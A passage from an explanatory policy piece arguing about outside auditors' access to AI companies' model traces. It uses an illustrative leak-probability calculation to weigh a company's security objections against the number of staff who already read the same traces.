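A company can also use a security standard as an excuse to exclude a critic. The simplest protection is to hold auditors to the same standard as contractors who handle the same traces. The company could lend smaller organisations secure laptops, as Anthropic does for METR, so they don't have to build their own secure systems.

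### Extra readers and extra copies

A company can argue that every new holder of traces adds some risk, however careful they are. Supporters of outside access can reply that the company's own staff and contractors already hold the same material. The strength of this reply depends largely on how many staff and contractors hold it.

Suppose 500 employees and contractors can read a set of traces, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking some each year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. Adding six equally careful auditors raises it to just under 40%. Even if each auditor is ten times as likely to leak, it rises only to 43%.

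If the company is stricter and lets only 20 people read those traces, the chance of a leak is 2%, and adding the six less careful auditors raises it to nearly 8%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a company with tight internal controls has a better case for limiting auditors than one that lets hundreds of people read the same text. An auditor may also see together material that the company normally keeps in separate teams, such as training records and monitoring alerts.

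The calculation covers leaks by people with access to an existing system. It does not cover the risk of creating a second archive on an auditor's servers, where one break-in could expose everything, however trustworthy the auditor's staff are. The company's argument is therefore strong against sending out copies of stored traces, but much weaker against letting a few more people read them on machines it already protects. Auditors who seek the same access as employees, as Apollo Research does, can reasonably be expected to accept the same security rules.

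Industry leaders seem to think the risk is manageable. The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum cites posts by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella as calls for companies to embed outside evaluators. A company that refuses access on security grounds should tell the auditor, or a neutral host, how many of its own staff and contractors can already open the traces.
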